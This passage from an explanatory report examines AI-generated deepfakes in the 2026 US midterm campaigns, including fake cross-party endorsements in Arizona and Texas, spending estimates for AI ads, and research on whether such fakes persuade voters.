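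Some campaigns answered complaints by calling their fakes jokes. Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, ran ads that falsely showed his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint. Patrick's campaign removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody", Walker reported. The Austin pictures contained no evident joke, so that defence would be much harder to make for them.

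### Invented friendships across party lines

Other fakes put politicians from opposite parties together. In January Paxton, then running against Senator John Cornyn for the Republican nomination, shared a video that used AI to show Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Dallas, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). In a Kentucky primary, an ad showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie holding hands and checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), described using AI to place opponents beside polarizing Democrats as a wider Republican tactic.

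These ads presented friendship with the other party as a disgrace because Paxton was addressing Republican primary voters. Biggs needed independents, so the Austin pictures presented it as a point in a candidate's favor. Crockett's campaign replied to the dancing video that bipartisanship is "something that most voters appreciate", and Biggs was counting on roughly that view.

### Invented supporters

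The closest match to the Austin pictures came from Fort Bend County, near Houston. Daniel Wong, a Republican, was the interim county judge, mainly an executive job in Texas, and was seeking a full term. On Friday, October 23, he posted a video of AI-generated Black "supporters" thanking him for help with work, groceries and electricity bills, then took it down, according to Raw Story's *Texas official under fire after deepfaked voter video surfaces* (2026), which relayed a Houston Chronicle report. Gray (2026) called the video viral in *Fort Bend County Judge race sparks controversy over AI endorsement video*.

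The video was a careless fake. In *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video*, Pedler (2026) described a hat with Wong's name misspelled, a roadside sign covered in illegible letters, and speakers whose voices sounded alike. Yet a caption posted with the video presented the people on screen as actual voters, thanking those "who made this video" and praising them for standing at the polls and taking "abuse from Democrats".

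Wong's communications director, Bobby Eberle, said a Black Democrat who supported Wong had made the video and sent it in unprompted. He acknowledged that it was AI-generated but said its creator had told him that everyone shown was a real supporter and had consented. Newsweek, which published Pedler's article, had not verified the claim of consent. The campaign may therefore have published a crude depiction of real endorsements, invented voters, or real people's faces used without permission. Wong's opponent, Dexter McCoy, accused him of "stealing the faces of ordinary people to fake support from Black voters".

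| | Austin pictures | Wong video |
|---|---|---|
| Who posted it | Two Turning Point activists | Wong's campaign |
| Who made it | Unknown | A Black Democrat who backed Wong, according to the campaign |
| Who appears in it | Someone who closely resembles a sitting legislator | Black voters, who the campaign says are real and consented |
| Did the people who posted it admit using AI? | No known admission | The campaign did, after complaints |
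| What the campaign said | It had no connection to the posts | It posted the video but did not produce it |
| What happened to the posts | Gone by September 18 | The campaign removed them |

Both fakes appeared to show support from people whom voters would expect to back the Democrat, and in both cases the candidate's campaign denied making them. A campaign that accepts material from enthusiastic supporters can benefit from a fake for a day or two and then blame someone else. That may have happened in Texas, but there is no evidence that the Arizona campaign knew about the pictures.

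Democrats used AI too. Crockett enlarged the crowd in one of her own ads, which also invents support, but doesn't use anyone's identity or imply that Republicans had joined her. In Maryland, the Democratic congressional candidate Harry Dunn showed AI-generated men in suits labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC", a pro-Israel lobbying group, throwing golden basketballs at a carnival. Andrew Cuomo, a former Democrat running for mayor of New York as an independent, appeared in an AI ad as a subway conductor and a window washer. None of these examples shows a recognisable Republican endorsing a Democrat.

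### How much did campaigns spend on AI ads?

The most useful count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It looks for AI ads by following news reports, searching for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and having its own staff watch for AI visuals. It then adds up what sponsors paid to run each ad, using estimates from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains the method and gives the May and September figures. Rogelberg reported the October figures.

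| Count up to | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% |
| October 11 | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 88% |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck credited it to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact, but did not say who had done the counting. It was probably the Wesleyan Media Project again. Deck wrote that the total was more than 3,000 times what campaigns had spent in 2024, which fits the project's finding of less than $50,000 for that year ($187 million is 3,740 times $50,000).

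Deck also wrote that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. If this figure comes from the Wesleyan count, it is more likely a share of spending than of the number of ads. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81 to 90 percent after October 11, the researchers would have had to find about 200 more ads, all Republican. For the Republican share of spending to rise from 88 to 90 percent, Republicans only needed to account for about 95 percent of the extra $50 million.

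These totals miss some ads, because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI and federal law does not require a disclaimer. But they also include many ads that are not deepfakes. Rogelberg noted that an ad could qualify by using AI in place of stock footage of a handshake. The growth since 2024 may be exaggerated, since reporters and researchers were looking much harder in 2026. The sum of $187 million is also less than 2 percent of the about $10.8 billion in political advertising that AdImpact projected in 2025 for the 2026 elections.

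The figures are almost no help in estimating how common pictures like those of Austin were, because the project counts advertisements on broadcast television, streaming television and digital outlets. Two activists who post a picture from their own accounts spend nothing, so their posts would add nothing to the total even if the researchers knew about them. Fakes that cost nothing to make or post are also the easiest to produce in large numbers. Nobody has published a reliable count of them, or a count that sorts AI ads by whether they invented words, friendships or support.

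The same caution applies to the Republican share. Travis Ridout, the project's co-director, attributed it to the party's more favourable view of AI. His explanation may be right for paid ads, but it does not show which party's supporters posted more unpaid fakes.

### Do political deepfakes persuade people?

Seven weeks before the election, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that nobody knew whether such ads would bring out voters. Experiments give part of an answer, but none described here tested a still picture of a state legislator endorsing the other party's candidate.

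Many people believe political deepfakes. In a study published in 2025, the political scientists Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,750 Americans a simulated news feed. Some came across an invented scandal about a well-known senator, presented as a deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and written versions were about as convincing. This suggests that a written post claiming "Lorena Austin supports Andy Biggs" might have worked about as well as the picture. But unlike the post, the picture could suggest an endorsement without stating a claim that anyone could check.

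Believing a fake can also change what people think of the person in it. Dobber and colleagues, in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic leader seemed to joke about the crucifixion. Those participants thought less of him than the others did, but no less of his party. The sample was small and the researchers tested only one video, but the study is more relevant to Austin's complaint than most because it measured harm to the person depicted. It suggests that the pictures were more likely to harm Austin than Democrats in general.

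A change of opinion does not always change a vote. Research on ordinary advertising is the best guide to the size of the effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched either campaign ads or an unrelated ad. The campaign ads moved opinions of the candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. Participants answered questions soon after watching, so the effect on election day was probably smaller.

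Field experiments, which test real campaign activity on real voters, support the same conclusion. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 49 of them, mostly on mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best estimate was that campaign contact has zero effect on which candidate voters choose in a general election. By that stage, most voters know which party they prefer, and one more message rarely changes their preference.

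Both studies came before realistic AI images. A deepfake could be more persuasive than an ordinary ad because viewers may take it for evidence instead of advertising. But an average effect several times larger than 0.7 points would still be small, and it would apply only to people who saw the image.

### Does an endorsement from the other party help?

In theory, an endorsement from the opposing party should help a candidate more than one from their own. Voters expect Republicans to support Biggs, so they learn little from another Republican endorsement. A Democratic legislator who backs him risks their career, so voters may reasonably think the legislator must have a good reason.

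Newspaper endorsements follow this pattern. In *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), Chiang and Knight used daily survey interviews from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns to compare readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. Endorsements of the Democrat from neutral or right-leaning papers moved readers more than those from left-leaning papers. The before-and-after comparison removes many ordinary differences between readers, but the study was not an experiment because the researchers could not choose who read which paper.

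Adam Berinsky found something similar in an experiment for *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), which tested ways to correct the false claim that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. A correction quoted from a Republican politician, who had no partisan reason to defend the law, worked better than one from a Democrat or a nonpartisan source.

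The Austin pictures could have had this advantage only with people who recognised Austin, since the posts probably gave no name. An unknown Democrat with a sign is weak evidence, because voters already know that some Democrats vote Republican. Viewers who recognised Austin were the most likely to find the endorsement surprising, but also the most likely to know Austin's politics and suspect a fake, or to hear the denial.

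Spanish-language signs might have worked differently, because even an unnamed supporter could have persuaded Spanish-speaking voters by seeming to belong to their community. None of the studies above tested that.

### Do labels and corrections undo the effect?

Altay and Gilardi, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain and found that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling a headline false. For a picture like Austin's, a notice that the depicted person denies it would therefore probably raise more doubt than a notice that AI made it.

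Labels may do even less to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. This has limited relevance to the Austin case, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a picture of an endorsement gives viewers no reason to support the candidate once they know that the endorsement never happened.

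Deepfakes can influence people even when they know the video is fake. In three experiments with 175 to 275 participants each, Clark and Lewandowsky (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some received an explicit warning beforehand that the video was fake, and many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. The researchers could not rule out that participants were partly responding to what they thought the task required. Walker reported a similar view from Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, that AI ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake.

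Later corrections also have limits. Emily Thorson, in *Belief Echoes* (2016), gave participants damaging false information about a candidate and corrected it immediately. They accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim. The Austin pictures might likewise have left some Democrats with a vague feeling that Austin was unreliable, even after they learned that the endorsement was fake. This is less likely with a fake endorsement than with a fake crime, because the correction shows Democrats that Austin did not betray them and was the victim of a deception.

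A fake may also hurt the candidate it promotes. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University found in 2024 that AI disclaimers on political ads hurt the candidate who ran the ad. An attack ad with the disclaimer made viewers think worse of its sponsor but not of its target. The Austin pictures carried no known disclaimer, but local radio, television and newspapers served a similar purpose by reporting that the pictures were, or might be, fakes promoting Biggs. If more people saw that coverage than saw the posts, the pictures may have lost him votes.

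Over time, voters may also stop trusting real material. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who can no longer tell what is true may be tempted to believe nothing. More than 70 percent of the AI ads in the October count had no disclaimer, so voters could not assume an ad without one was real.

### How much could the Austin pictures have mattered?

Hobbs won in 2022 by 17,117 votes. Suppose the pictures were as persuasive as an average ad in the 2016 experiments, so that 0.7 percent of the people who saw them switched from Hobbs to Biggs. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so about 1.2 million voters would have had to see the pictures to overcome a margin that size. That is nearly half of everyone who voted for governor in 2022. Nobody knows how many people saw the pictures, but two activists' posts that were gone within 18 days could hardly have reached that many. If 20,000 voters saw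 them, 140 would have switched under the same assumption.

Austin's own race was smaller, so fewer lost votes could have changed the result. In 2024 Austin finished 3,146 votes ahead of the stronger of the two Republicans. For Austin to lose an equally close race because of the pictures, about that many supporters, or one in ten of the district's registered Democrats, would have had to abandon Austin without switching to a Republican. Such a large effect is very unlikely even if everyone who saw the pictures lived in District 9, especially as Austin quickly denied them. A loss of a few dozen votes is more plausible, but would matter only in an extremely close race.

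### The election result

Hobbs beat Biggs on November 3. The Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, and secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, won re-election the same day. The Secretary of State's official canvass lists Hobbs's certified margin, but the margin can't show how the pictures affected the vote. Biggs might have lost by slightly more or slightly less without them. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare voters who saw the pictures with similar voters who did not, and the election result combines both groups.

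The Democratic sweep makes the pictures an even less likely explanation for Biggs's loss. They promoted only him, but Republicans also lost other statewide races, so voters were probably responding to something broader. Comparing his vote with that of other Republicans on the ballot would help account for the national mood, but the difference would still reflect everything else specific to his race, including his record on the 2020 election, his opponent and the $18 million Turning Point had put into supporting him.

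After the election, Arizona Capitol Times described a dispute over whether Turning Point or the national mood was to blame for the Republican losses. That dispute has the same problem, because both sides were judging a campaign that included millions of dollars of advertising and the choice of candidates. Even if Turning Point's critics were right that the group hurt its own side, two activists' deleted posts could have been only a very small part of the reason.
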